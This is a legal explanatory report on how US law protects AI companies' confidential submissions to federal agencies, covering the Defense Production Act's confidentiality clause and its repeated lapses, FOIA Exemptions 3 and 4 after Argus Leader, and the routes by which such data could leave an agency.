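# Statutory confidentiality protections for AI information submitted to US federal agencies

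## What AI information federal agencies receive and how it could get out

Companies that build advanced AI models or run the data centers behind them give US federal agencies information they would not publish, such as how they train and protect their models, where their largest groups of AI chips are, and what went wrong in safety tests. Whether that information stays secret depends mostly on laws much older than the technology. The main ones are the confidentiality clause of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense; two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act; and the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that binds federal employees. Each covers only some of the ways information can leave an agency.

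### Disclosure is the default

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, lets any person, American or not, ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency should black out that part and release the rest. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue.

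FOIA does not apply to private businesses, according to the Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs*, so nobody can use it to demand test results from an AI company. But it can apply to a copy of those results in an agency's files. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, the Supreme Court has held that "agency records" include material an agency obtained from someone else, as long as the agency controls it when the request arrives. Once a company (the "submitter" in this area of law) hands over a file, the agency's copy is therefore open to release by default, and the agency needs a reason to withhold it.

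The most relevant exemptions here are Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that comes from a person and is privileged or confidential, and Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute requires or allows the agency to withhold. Under most exemptions, the agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects. This condition does not apply where another law prohibits the disclosure.

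A secrecy duty set by statute is worth more to a submitter than an agency's promise. If an official assures a company in writing that the agency will keep its safety results confidential, the assurance may help later, because courts have considered such assurances when deciding whether information is "confidential" under FOIA's Exemption 4. But it cannot cancel the agency's duties under FOIA, and a later official may disagree with it. When Congress has written the duty into law, the agency has no general discretion to drop it, and an employee who breaks it may face prosecution. Even so, a statute's wording can include exceptions that allow disclosure.

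Both defaults can apply at the same agency on the same subject. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs industrial surveys and export controls, proposed AI reporting rules in 2024, it planned to treat companies' reports as confidential. But it treated their comments on the proposal as public by default. A commenter with business secrets had to begin the file name with "BC", mark the pages, justify the secrecy and supply a public version. BIS would assume that a file whose name began with neither "BC" nor "P" was public, and post it online.

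### Compelled reporting under Executive Order 14110

The federal government first sought to collect this kind of information systematically under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

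One group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful across many contexts, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. These companies had to report their training activities and plans, who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Until the government issued testing guidance, the test reports had to include any results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation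 of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a networked set of AI chips that can train or run models together. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order's legal basis affected the confidentiality of the information collected. According to Rozenshtein (2026), *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Biden used Title VII of the DPA, which contains the act's information-gathering authority. That title includes section 705, and section 705(d) limits disclosure of information that the government obtains under section 705. The clause would not have covered information requested under some other authority.

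BIS began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford event. In *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note dated the day the survey went out, the law firm Akin Gump expected the answers to cover some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies.

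### The 2024 proposed rule

On September 11, 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-time survey with regular reporting. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) set two triggers, either of which would have been enough:

- a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines are connected by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

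A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum. The executive order's interim test for clusters used a lower networking speed, 100 gigabits per second, and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS dropped the single-data-center condition from its text. It also left models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, to a separate survey.

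On January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 each year, a covered company was to e-mail BIS a notice of any activity above the thresholds that it planned for the following six months. The notice could be brief. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

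The sensitive material would have come in the answers. BIS's questions had to address four topics:

1. training activities, current and planned, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process;
2. who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them;
3. the results of red-team tests, and what the company did in response to meet safety objectives;
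4. other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

BIS could also ask about matters beyond the four topics, which all concern models. The duty to report a cluster's location came from the executive order, so under the rule BIS would have had to ask for the location in its follow-up questions. The rule would have let BIS only collect information. As the law firm Steptoe noted, it gave BIS no power to make a company change its security or testing.

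BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. With so few companies, a well-informed competitor could learn a good deal from a published total, or even from the number of companies that reported a planned run. An agency that surveys thousands of manufacturers, by contrast, can publish totals without revealing any one company's information. BIS called the AI developers' information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

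None of this became a standing duty. Mondaq recounts that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) described the repeal on January 24. The rule stayed a proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) classed it as not finalized in November 2024, and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the September 2024 proposal. However, BIS had already collected answers to the survey. Revoking the order ended the instruction to gather more, but did not by itself return or destroy what companies had submitted. Whatever BIS still holds can be requested under FOIA, subject to the exemptions.

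### Voluntary testing and export licensing

Agencies now also receive AI information through other channels, including voluntary testing before release, which President Trump set up through Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for a security review of up to 30 days. The White House completed the detailed framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government has promised those companies about secrecy, or on what legal basis.

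Export licensing is the other channel. A company that applies to BIS for a license has to describe the item, its recipient and its intended use. For years these applications mostly concerned chips and other hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them 18 days later. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. If the practice continues, license files could include details about models as well as chips.

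Mandatory reporting could also return. A bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026 would require transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. The confidentiality laws that apply depend on how a company submits its information, so two agencies could hold nearly identical test results under different rules.

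### Five ways out of an agency

**Release under FOIA.** FOIA governs this route through Exemptions 3 and 4 and, for classified records, Exemption 1. A current lawsuit gives some idea of how these exemptions apply to AI records. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes how the nonprofit requested the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and sued on September 1. BIS is among the agencies that had to respond. On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none.

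Of those 30 records, 28 are messages from officials to AI labs about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government justified withholding them by saying officials had taken the partners' names from confidential customer lists the government received for national security purposes. Information that companies submit can evidently end up in documents that officials write, so a search for a company's original filing would not find every copy of its secrets. The government invoked Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 together, and for Exemption 3 it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, not the DPA. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds, so for now they are only the government's arguments about what the law allows.

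**Disclosure by an official.** An employee might leak a document, mention a detail in a speech or put too much into a published report. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. If the government obtained the information under section 705 of the DPA, the DPA also prohibits publishing or disclosing it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

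**Sharing inside government.** FOIA's exemptions concern release to the public and do not stop one agency from passing a file to another. The DPA clause and the Trade Secrets Act restrict "disclosure", but it is unclear how far that word covers a transfer between two federal offices. Sharing is also part of the purpose of BIS's surveys, which it carries out at the request of other bodies, including parts of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Reporting lines can also change. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report suggests that a submitter cannot safely assume that only the office it dealt with has an interest in its file, though it does not establish that any company's data was shared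 as a result of the change.

**A demand from Congress.** FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so an agency cannot rely on a FOIA exemption to refuse a committee's request, even if the same exemption would block a journalist's. The public cannot use FOIA to get the records from the committee, because the act does not apply to records that Congress holds. FOIA also does not govern whether the committee publishes them.

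**Theft.** An intruder can copy files from an agency's network without filing a records request, so exemptions from disclosure don't prevent theft. Computer-crime and economic-espionage laws criminalize it, and federal information-security law requires agencies to protect their systems. The confidentiality statutes add little protection because they restrain officials who hold the information lawfully, and a foreign intelligence service has no reason to obey them.

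## The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

Section 705(d) of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers information "obtained under this section" if the president deems it confidential or the person who furnished it requests confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose that information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully violates this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

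The clause gives a company's answers to a BIS survey about the strongest confidentiality protection an unclassified document can get. However, courts may not accept it as a reason to refuse a FOIA request, and it lapses whenever Congress fails to renew the act in time.

### The wording

The clause covers information "obtained under this section," so protection depends on which power the government used, not on what the information is about. Section 705(a) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Since 2003 this power has expressly included studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. A list of cluster locations sent in answer to a section 705 survey therefore qualifies, but the same list attached to an export license application does not.

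Section 705(a) requires regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, and that no responsible agency already has adequate data. If a court decided that a survey of AI developers went beyond section 705, a requester could argue that the government did not obtain the answers "under this section" and that the confidentiality clause therefore does not protect them. The wording does not settle the question, but the better reading is probably that "under this section" refers to the power officials invoked, because otherwise companies that obeyed a defective demand would have less protection than companies that obeyed a valid one.

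The clause protects information if either the president deems it confidential or the submitter asks for confidentiality. Neither condition depends on whether the information is secret, has commercial value or would hurt anyone if released.

Only "the person furnishing such information" can request confidential treatment. If a cloud company's report on its computing cluster describes a customer's training run, the customer cannot make that request. Under the clause, the customer's information is protected only if the cloud company asks or the government deems the whole report confidential.

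**"Shall not be published or disclosed."** The ban is not limited to federal employees, since the penalty applies to "any person". A contractor who processes survey answers for BIS would fall within it. The clause has no exception for statistics that combine several companies' answers, so it leaves open how much an agency can publish when only a handful of companies replied. It also has no exception for the submitter's consent, although a company that wants its answers made public can usually just publish them. (Whether an official "discloses" a file by passing it to another agency or to Congress is a separate dispute.)

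The only ground for lifting the ban on disclosure is national defense. Suppose BIS learned from a developer's safety results that a model could break into the control systems of power plants, and wanted to warn the plants' operators. An official could plausibly find that withholding the results would be contrary to the national defense. That finding would be much harder to make for evidence that a model gives bad medical advice, however useful the evidence might be to hospitals. The clause does not require the president to notify the submitter first, hold a hearing or give reasons.

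The clause punishes only willful disclosure, so an employee who puts a survey answer in a public folder by mistake has not committed this crime. Section 705(c) sets the same maximum punishment for a company that willfully refuses to answer. The $10,000 maximum fine is probably out of date in practice, because federal sentencing law (18 U.S.C. 3571) generally allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual convicted of an offense of this grade. The clause does not entitle the submitter to compensation.

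### How BIS applies it

BIS implements the clause through 15 CFR 702.3, *Confidential information* (2015). It treats as confidential everything that companies submit in response to its surveys under that part of the regulations, and companies do not have to mark pages or justify confidentiality. The 2024 proposal to require regular AI reporting would have put that requirement in the same part, so the quarterly notices and the answers to BIS's questions would have been protected automatically.

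The regulation still allows a company to request confidential treatment, for which one sentence in a cover letter is enough. A careful company would do so because BIS can amend the rule that contains its blanket designation. A request is the other statutory trigger and does not depend on the regulation.

The president has delegated the power to protect this information, and to override that protection, to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The Under Secretary can therefore lift the protection without a decision by the president, and BIS is also the agency that collected the information and may want to use it.

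BIS still uses its survey power. In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), according to a notice reposted by Newsroom America.

### Related rules

BIS has a stricter rule for another kind of report. When a foreign government buys American weapons, it often demands something in return, such as local production or investment, and the American firm reports these "offsets" to BIS. Under 15 CFR 701.5 (*Confidentiality*), BIS may not publicly disclose a firm's report unless an authorized official of the firm specifically permits it in writing, and the rule has no national-defense override. BIS may still use combined data from the reports in its summary to Congress.

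For an AI developer worried about publication, the offset rule would be better than section 705(d) because the developer could veto it. But the offset rule is narrower in that it restricts only public disclosure, whereas the ban in section 705(d) is not expressly limited to public disclosure.

Section 4818 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Data collection authority of President*, is a near-copy of the DPA clause in the title that governs the armed forces. It has the same two triggers, the same ban on disclosure and the same override. It applies to information the president collects to administer certain chapters on the defense industry, and it defines "national defense" more narrowly, as military and atomic energy production or construction, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling, space and directly related activity.

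Unlike the DPA, section 4818 has no expiry date. The government could in principle use it to survey AI companies whose work bears on those chapters, and the answers would stay protected whatever happened to the DPA. But section 4818 protects only information obtained under its own subsection (a), so BIS cannot later use it to protect answers collected under section 705.

Section 710(f) of the DPA also punishes federal officers and employees, including members of Congress, who use confidential information from their jobs to speculate on a commodity exchange, or who disclose it to help someone else speculate. An official who learned where a company planned to build a huge cluster and then bet on electricity futures might violate it. Telling a reporter about the cluster would not violate section 710(f), though section 705(d) could apply.

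### Does the clause defeat a FOIA request?

A confidentiality statute blocks a FOIA request only if it qualifies under Exemption 3. If section 705(d) qualifies, BIS can withhold a survey answer without showing that release would cause foreseeable harm or that the information is commercial. If it does not, BIS must rely on another exemption, most likely Exemption 4.

Exemption 3 used to be easier to meet. It originally covered anything "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute". The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) explains that the Supreme Court held in the 1975 *Robertson* case that an aviation statute met this standard even though it let the agency decide whether to withhold information. Congress amended the exemption the next year to overturn that ruling.

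Since then a statute has had to pass one of two tests, which the Department of Justice quotes in its guide to FOIA:

- it requires the agency to withhold the material in a way that leaves "no discretion on the issue"; or
- it sets "particular criteria for withholding", or it names "particular types of matters" that agencies are to withhold.

The OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, which became law on October 28 of that year, added the further condition that a statute must cite Exemption 3 specifically. An earlier edition of the Department of Justice's guide notes that this condition applies only to statutes enacted after the act. Section 705(d) does not cite Exemption 3, but it dates from 1950 and does not need to. A requester might reply that Congress enacted the clause again when it revived the lapsed DPA in 2025. That argument seems weak, because an extension changes the expiry date in a different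 section and leaves the text of section 705 unchanged.

The harder question is whether the clause passes either of the two main tests.

The government's case under the "no discretion" test is that once a company has asked for confidentiality, the employee handling a FOIA request must withhold the company's answer, and only the president may choose to release it, on one narrow ground. A requester would respond that "no discretion" means none, and that the Under Secretary who heads BIS can now make the president's choice. On this view, if the Under Secretary can release a document after weighing national defense, BIS has some discretion on the issue.

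Under the other test, the government can argue that "information obtained under this section" is a particular type of matter. *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) gives some support for defining a type by how the government got the information, since the Supreme Court accepted the Census Act's protection for the data people supply in census returns. But census returns are all much alike, while section 705 reaches almost any book, record or property that could help administer the DPA. The government could also point to national defense as a "particular criterion", but the clause makes it a criterion for releasing information. For withholding, the clause requires only that the president deem the information confidential or that the company ask for confidentiality, and Congress set no criterion for either.

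The worst precedent for the government is *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps*, a 1978 D.C. Circuit decision cited in the Exemption 3 chapter of the Justice Department's guide. The court held that the confidentiality clause in the export control law of the time did not qualify under Exemption 3. That clause had the same two triggers, and it let officials release information if they found withholding contrary to the "national interest". To pass the second test, the court said, a statute had to show that Congress had seen a danger in releasing particular data and had given officials a formula for judging when that danger was present.

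"National defense" is narrower than "national interest", and the government would rely heavily on that difference. It could also point out that Congress gave this override to the president personally. Still, the two clauses are so alike that a requester would probably begin with the stronger case. FOIA also lets any requester, including one in California or Texas, sue in the District of Columbia, where *Kreps* binds the trial judges.

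The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists statutes that courts have accepted and omits those that courts have rejected. A statute could be missing because a court rejected it or because no court has been asked to rule on it. The department's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* counts how often agencies relied on each statute in a year, such as 12 uses of a crop insurance provision across three departments. Even a long record of Commerce citing the DPA clause would show only that Commerce believes the clause qualifies. Requesters rarely sue over a refusal, so an agency can use a doubtful statute for years.

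A submitter should therefore treat section 705(d) as a strong restraint on officials who might volunteer its information, but an uncertain defense against a requester who sues. It makes sense for the company to prepare a case under Exemption 4 when it files, because it then has the relevant facts at hand, such as who in the firm can see the information and what a competitor could do with it.

### The clause keeps expiring

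Most of the DPA is temporary, and section 705 is part of the temporary portion. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the four provisions that escape the expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. Congress has reauthorized parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950. The recent renewals have become very short:

| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
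|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | August 13, 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| H.R. 5371, a stopgap funding law | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The act lapsed for about six weeks, from September 30, 2025 until President Trump signed the first of these stopgaps on November 12 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 5371 Signed into Law*, 2025). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) gives the signing date of the latest stopgap but does not mention the DPA by name. Section 2004 of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends the act by replacing "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changes nothing else in the act.

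Congress had not renewed the DPA again by December 3. That day, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate majority leader had taken a first procedural step toward combining another stopgap with the annual defense bill. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quoted a senator who expected a stopgap lasting until February or March. Either bill could extend the DPA, as both kinds have since 2025, but the DPA may also lapse again.

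The government's current refusal to release its AI testing records relies partly on another confidentiality law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the September stopgap published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, gives that law the same expiry date as the DPA, December 11. The 2015 law has a provision that keeps its rules in effect for information obtained before it expires, but the DPA has no provision as clear.

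### What a lapse does to information already collected

BIS obtained AI companies' answers to its 2024 survey while section 705 was in force. If the section expires, can an official disclose those answers the next day?

The most natural argument for continued protection comes from section 705, which lets the president obtain information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Congress evidently meant this power to last longer than the rest of the act, for instance to finish investigations. It would be strange if the power to collect confidential information continued after the duty to protect it had ended. If this reading is right, the 2024 answers would stay protected during a lapse of a few weeks, or even a year.

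The expiry provision, section 717(a), titled *Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code, supports the opposite reading. It ends all of Title VII except a few named sections, which do not include section 705. A court would have to choose between a specific phrase that has no effect if section 705 expires with the act and a list of exceptions that omits section 705. Courts try to avoid readings that make words meaningless, which favors the submitter. The question could soon matter in practice if BIS's additive manufacturing survey rests on section 705, as its industrial surveys normally do, because some companies may submit answers after December 11.

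Three savings provisions might also help, but none was written with stored secrets in mind.

Section 717(c) keeps in force any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" before the expiry. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone cited it in *Defense Production Act Lapse* to explain why existing priority orders for the military remained binding. A submitter could argue that the government's duty of secrecy is an "other obligation". But "entered into" suggests an agreement, and a company that answers a mandatory survey has not agreed to anything. The argument would be stronger if BIS had given the company a written promise in exchange for extra information.

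Section 706(b) is more useful. It provides that the end of any section does not defeat a suit or prosecution over a "right, liability, or offense incurred or committed" before the end date. An official who leaked survey answers before the confidentiality clause expired could plainly still face trial afterward. A company could also argue that it acquired a right to secrecy when it submitted the information, and can enforce that right against a disclosure planned for later. That argument would not support prosecuting a leak that happened during the lapse, because the offense would not have come before the end date. Section 706 is itself temporary, but it would serve no purpose if it expired along with the sections whose rights and liabilities it preserves.

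Under the general savings statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, penalties and liabilities already incurred under a temporary federal law survive its expiration unless that law provides otherwise. An official who leaked information before the lapse could therefore still be penalized, even if section 706(b) does not preserve that liability. But the savings statute does not create a continuing duty of confidentiality, so it adds little protection for a file that an official first discloses during the lapse.

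The closest FOIA case is the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), in which a nonprofit had asked the Commerce Department for information from export license applications. Commerce relied on a confidentiality provision in the Export Administration Act, which had repeatedly expired while the president kept the export rules in force under emergency powers. Over a dissent, the court allowed Commerce to withhold the information under Exemption 3. The decision helps submitters because it means an expired statute can still justify withholding under FOIA. But another statute supported the export system between renewals, and Congress had shown that it wanted the confidentiality to continue. No emergency statute similarly supports BIS surveys when the DPA lapses.

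The clause's history also supports both sides. Wartime price controls under the DPA ended on April 30, 1953. Two months later, Congress added a paragraph declaring that everything the Office of Price Stabilization had collected and not made public by April 30 was confidential. Congress therefore thought that the information should stay confidential after the program ended. But a requester could cite the decision to add the paragraph as evidence that such protection is not automatic. Congress repealed the paragraph in 1992.

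Congress has sometimes extended the act after it lapsed and backdated the extension to cover the gap. According to the notes to section 717, it did this in August 1991, December 1991 and October 1992. Backdating can restore the civil duty to keep information confidential, but it cannot make a published document secret again. Nor can it make a disclosure during the gap a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

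The 2024 answers are probably still protected during a short lapse, mainly because of the two-year phrase and the reasoning of the export case. Of the protections, the criminal penalty for a new leak is most likely to fail. The practical risk is smaller than the legal uncertainty suggests, because Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act do not expire. The DPA's renewal has also become tied to government funding, so a lapse may well coincide with a shutdown, when many FOIA offices are closed. But a company deciding how much detail to put in an answer would be justified in assuming that section 705(d) will not always be in force.

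### The pending overhaul

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would reduce the expiry problem. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A draft amendment dated June 16, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have put the bill's overhaul into the annual defense bill.

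As reported, the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. It would renumber section 705 as section 305 but keep it among the temporary provisions, so the same questions would arise again in five years. The only change to the wording of the confidentiality clause would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. The fine for speculating with confidential information would rise by the same amount. The bill would also strike section 723, where Congress placed the offset reporting requirement in 2009, and so remove the statutory basis for the stricter consent rule.

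Other changes would affect the clause indirectly. The president could obtain only information "necessary" to administer the act, rather than information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and could not use the section to collect sensitive personal information. Companies would presumably welcome the narrower power, which would make an overly broad survey easier to challenge. But the clause protects only what the government obtains under that power, so a requester could use the same argument to seek the companies' answers.

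The bill would also send every civil action challenging a step taken under the DPA directly to the D.C. Circuit. That might include a company's suit to stop the Under Secretary from using the override. FOIA requesters would presumably still start in the district courts, since they sue under FOIA. Adding a citation to Exemption 3 would be the simplest way to strengthen the clause against their suits, but the bill does not add one.

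## The FOIA exemption for confidential business information after Argus Leader

If a court decides that section 705(d) of the DPA does not qualify under Exemption 3, or if the clause has lapsed, an agency that wants to withhold a company's information will usually turn to Exemption 4. The agency must then prove either that the information is a trade secret or that it is commercial or financial, came from a person, and is privileged or confidential. For requests made after June 30, 2016, the agency generally must also show foreseeable harm.

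"Confidential" used to be the hardest element to prove. If a company had been compelled to submit information, the agency usually had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abolished that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Now the information is confidential if the company keeps it private and the government received it under a promise of privacy. Agencies have still lost two important recent cases because they had not shown that the information was "commercial".

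### Trade secrets

A trade secret falls under Exemption 4 without further proof that it is commercial or confidential. The term is broad in ordinary business law, where the 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, extended it to almost any information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition for FOIA in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983) and adopted a narrower one. Under the narrower definition, a business must keep the plan, formula, process or device secret and use it to make or process goods, and it must have commercial value and result from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must also relate directly to the production process.

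The Tenth Circuit adopted the same definition in 1990. It reasoned that the Restatement's definition would make all confidential commercial information a trade secret, leaving the rest of Exemption 4 with nothing to cover.

According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, courts have accepted drug formulas, manufacturing methods and the quantity of menthol in each brand of cigarette as trade secrets. They have declined to treat facts about a finished product as trade secrets. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit held that information about an airbag's features and performance was not a trade secret because it did not describe how the manufacturer made the airbag. On this reasoning, a description of how a company trains an AI model is more likely to qualify as a trade secret than a list of the model's capabilities.

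A company can lose trade secret protection by allowing the government to share its documents. In a Tenth Circuit case about blueprints for an aircraft first built in 1935, the owner had once allowed the government to lend or release them. The court said that such permission ends the secrecy, but it still upheld the government's decision to withhold them because the permission was no longer in effect and the requester had not disputed that this made the blueprints secret again.

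Few cases depend on the definition of a trade secret. The overwhelming majority of Exemption 4 disputes are about commercial or financial information.

### What counts as commercial

Litigants rarely argue about the word "financial", which covers even an individual's personal finances. "Commercial" was also easy to satisfy for decades, because the D.C. Circuit treated a record as commercial if the submitter had a "commercial interest" in it. Submitters that are not businesses, such as charities, hospitals and universities, can also hold commercial information.

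Safety data can also be commercial. In *Public Citizen*, medical device manufacturers had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on the health and safety record of their products. The D.C. Circuit found the data commercial because it would help the manufacturers win approval to sell the devices. It reached the same conclusion about safety reports that a nonprofit consortium of electric utilities had prepared for its members. The reports described how nuclear plants operated, what had gone wrong in them and how well certain suppliers' products worked. A report about a safety problem can therefore fall under Exemption 4 even when the public has a strong interest in the problem.

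Courts had little reason to examine the word "commercial" closely while litigation focused on competitive harm. After 2019, "confidential" became easier to prove and some judges began to examine "commercial" more closely, as the legal scholar Deepa Varadarajan describes in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*. In 2021, for example, a federal court in New York held that consumers' complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial information.

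The leading case concerns execution drugs. In July 2019 the Justice Department announced that it would resume federal executions using pentobarbital. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the Bureau of Prisons for its records on buying the drug. The bureau withheld the suppliers' names and any contract terms that might identify them, such as prices, quantities and expiration dates. It argued that opponents of the death penalty would harass the suppliers and hurt their business if they were identified.

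The D.C. Circuit ruled that this was not enough. Judge Pillard explained in *CREW v. DOJ* (2023) that information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must concern trade or profit. Commercial damage from bad publicity does not make it commercial. Pillard relied partly on the wording of Exemption 4, where "commercial" describes the information, whereas the exemption for personnel and medical files expressly depends on what disclosure would do. She also warned that the bureau's theory would let an agency and a contractor hide nearly anything by agreeing to keep it secret, and would make public scrutiny itself a reason for withholding.

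The court left open the possibility that a supplier's name can be commercial. It sent the case back to the district court, where the bureau could try to show that these names were commercial.

The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in Judge Johnstone's July 30 opinion in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). A nonprofit news organization had requested reports in which federal contractors counted their employees in ten job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The Labor Department released the reports of contractors that did not object, but withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that did. The case concerned five of the objectors, from a group that the department had chosen to represent the rest.

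Allied Universal, the country's largest provider of security guards, had perhaps the best argument. It sells hours of guards' time, so a competitor that knew how many guards it employed could estimate how much it was able to sell. The court found this connection too indirect because the reports did not include the guards' wages, schedules or work locations, and the company's sales and profits also depended on costs that the reports did not cover. The court held that information is commercial if someone made it to be sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, and that a count of employees alone meets neither condition.

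The qualifier "on its own" matters because a report that combined the number of guards with their wages and locations might well reveal enough about the business to qualify. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the trial judge's requirement that commercial information have commercial value. Under its reading, a company's prices are commercial even if no competitor could profit from knowing them.

These decisions weaken some older ones. In 2015, a federal judge in Washington let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program because disclosure could affect the companies commercially. After *CREW*, that reason is not enough by itself. The government may have a stronger argument for withholding the names of the "trusted partners" in its AI testing records, because it says officials took the names from confidential customer lists. Courts have long accepted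 customer lists as commercial.

Federal judges have disagreed about whether information on corporate compliance programs is commercial. A judge in Washington held in 2018 that a description of a company's program was commercial because the company had a commercial interest in it. A judge in New York held in 2021 that information about the design and repair of Volkswagen's program was not commercial, because the government had not shown that it was closely connected to matters like sales or inventories. The New York approach fits better with *CREW*. An agency that holds a company's internal safety procedures should therefore be ready to explain how they relate to the product or service the company sells.

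These rulings are in some tension with *Argus Leader*, where the Supreme Court said that judges should give FOIA's exemptions a fair reading and may not add limits that Congress did not write. The D.C. and Ninth Circuits still said that courts should read the exemptions narrowly. But both relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "commercial", so their conclusions could stand without the narrow-reading rule.

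### Information from outside the government

A "person" can be an individual, a company, a nonprofit, a state or a foreign government, but not a federal agency. The information can be about someone other than the person who supplied it. If a cloud company describes a customer's training run to an agency, Exemption 4 can protect the customer's commercial interests, even though the customer cannot request confidential treatment under the DPA clause.

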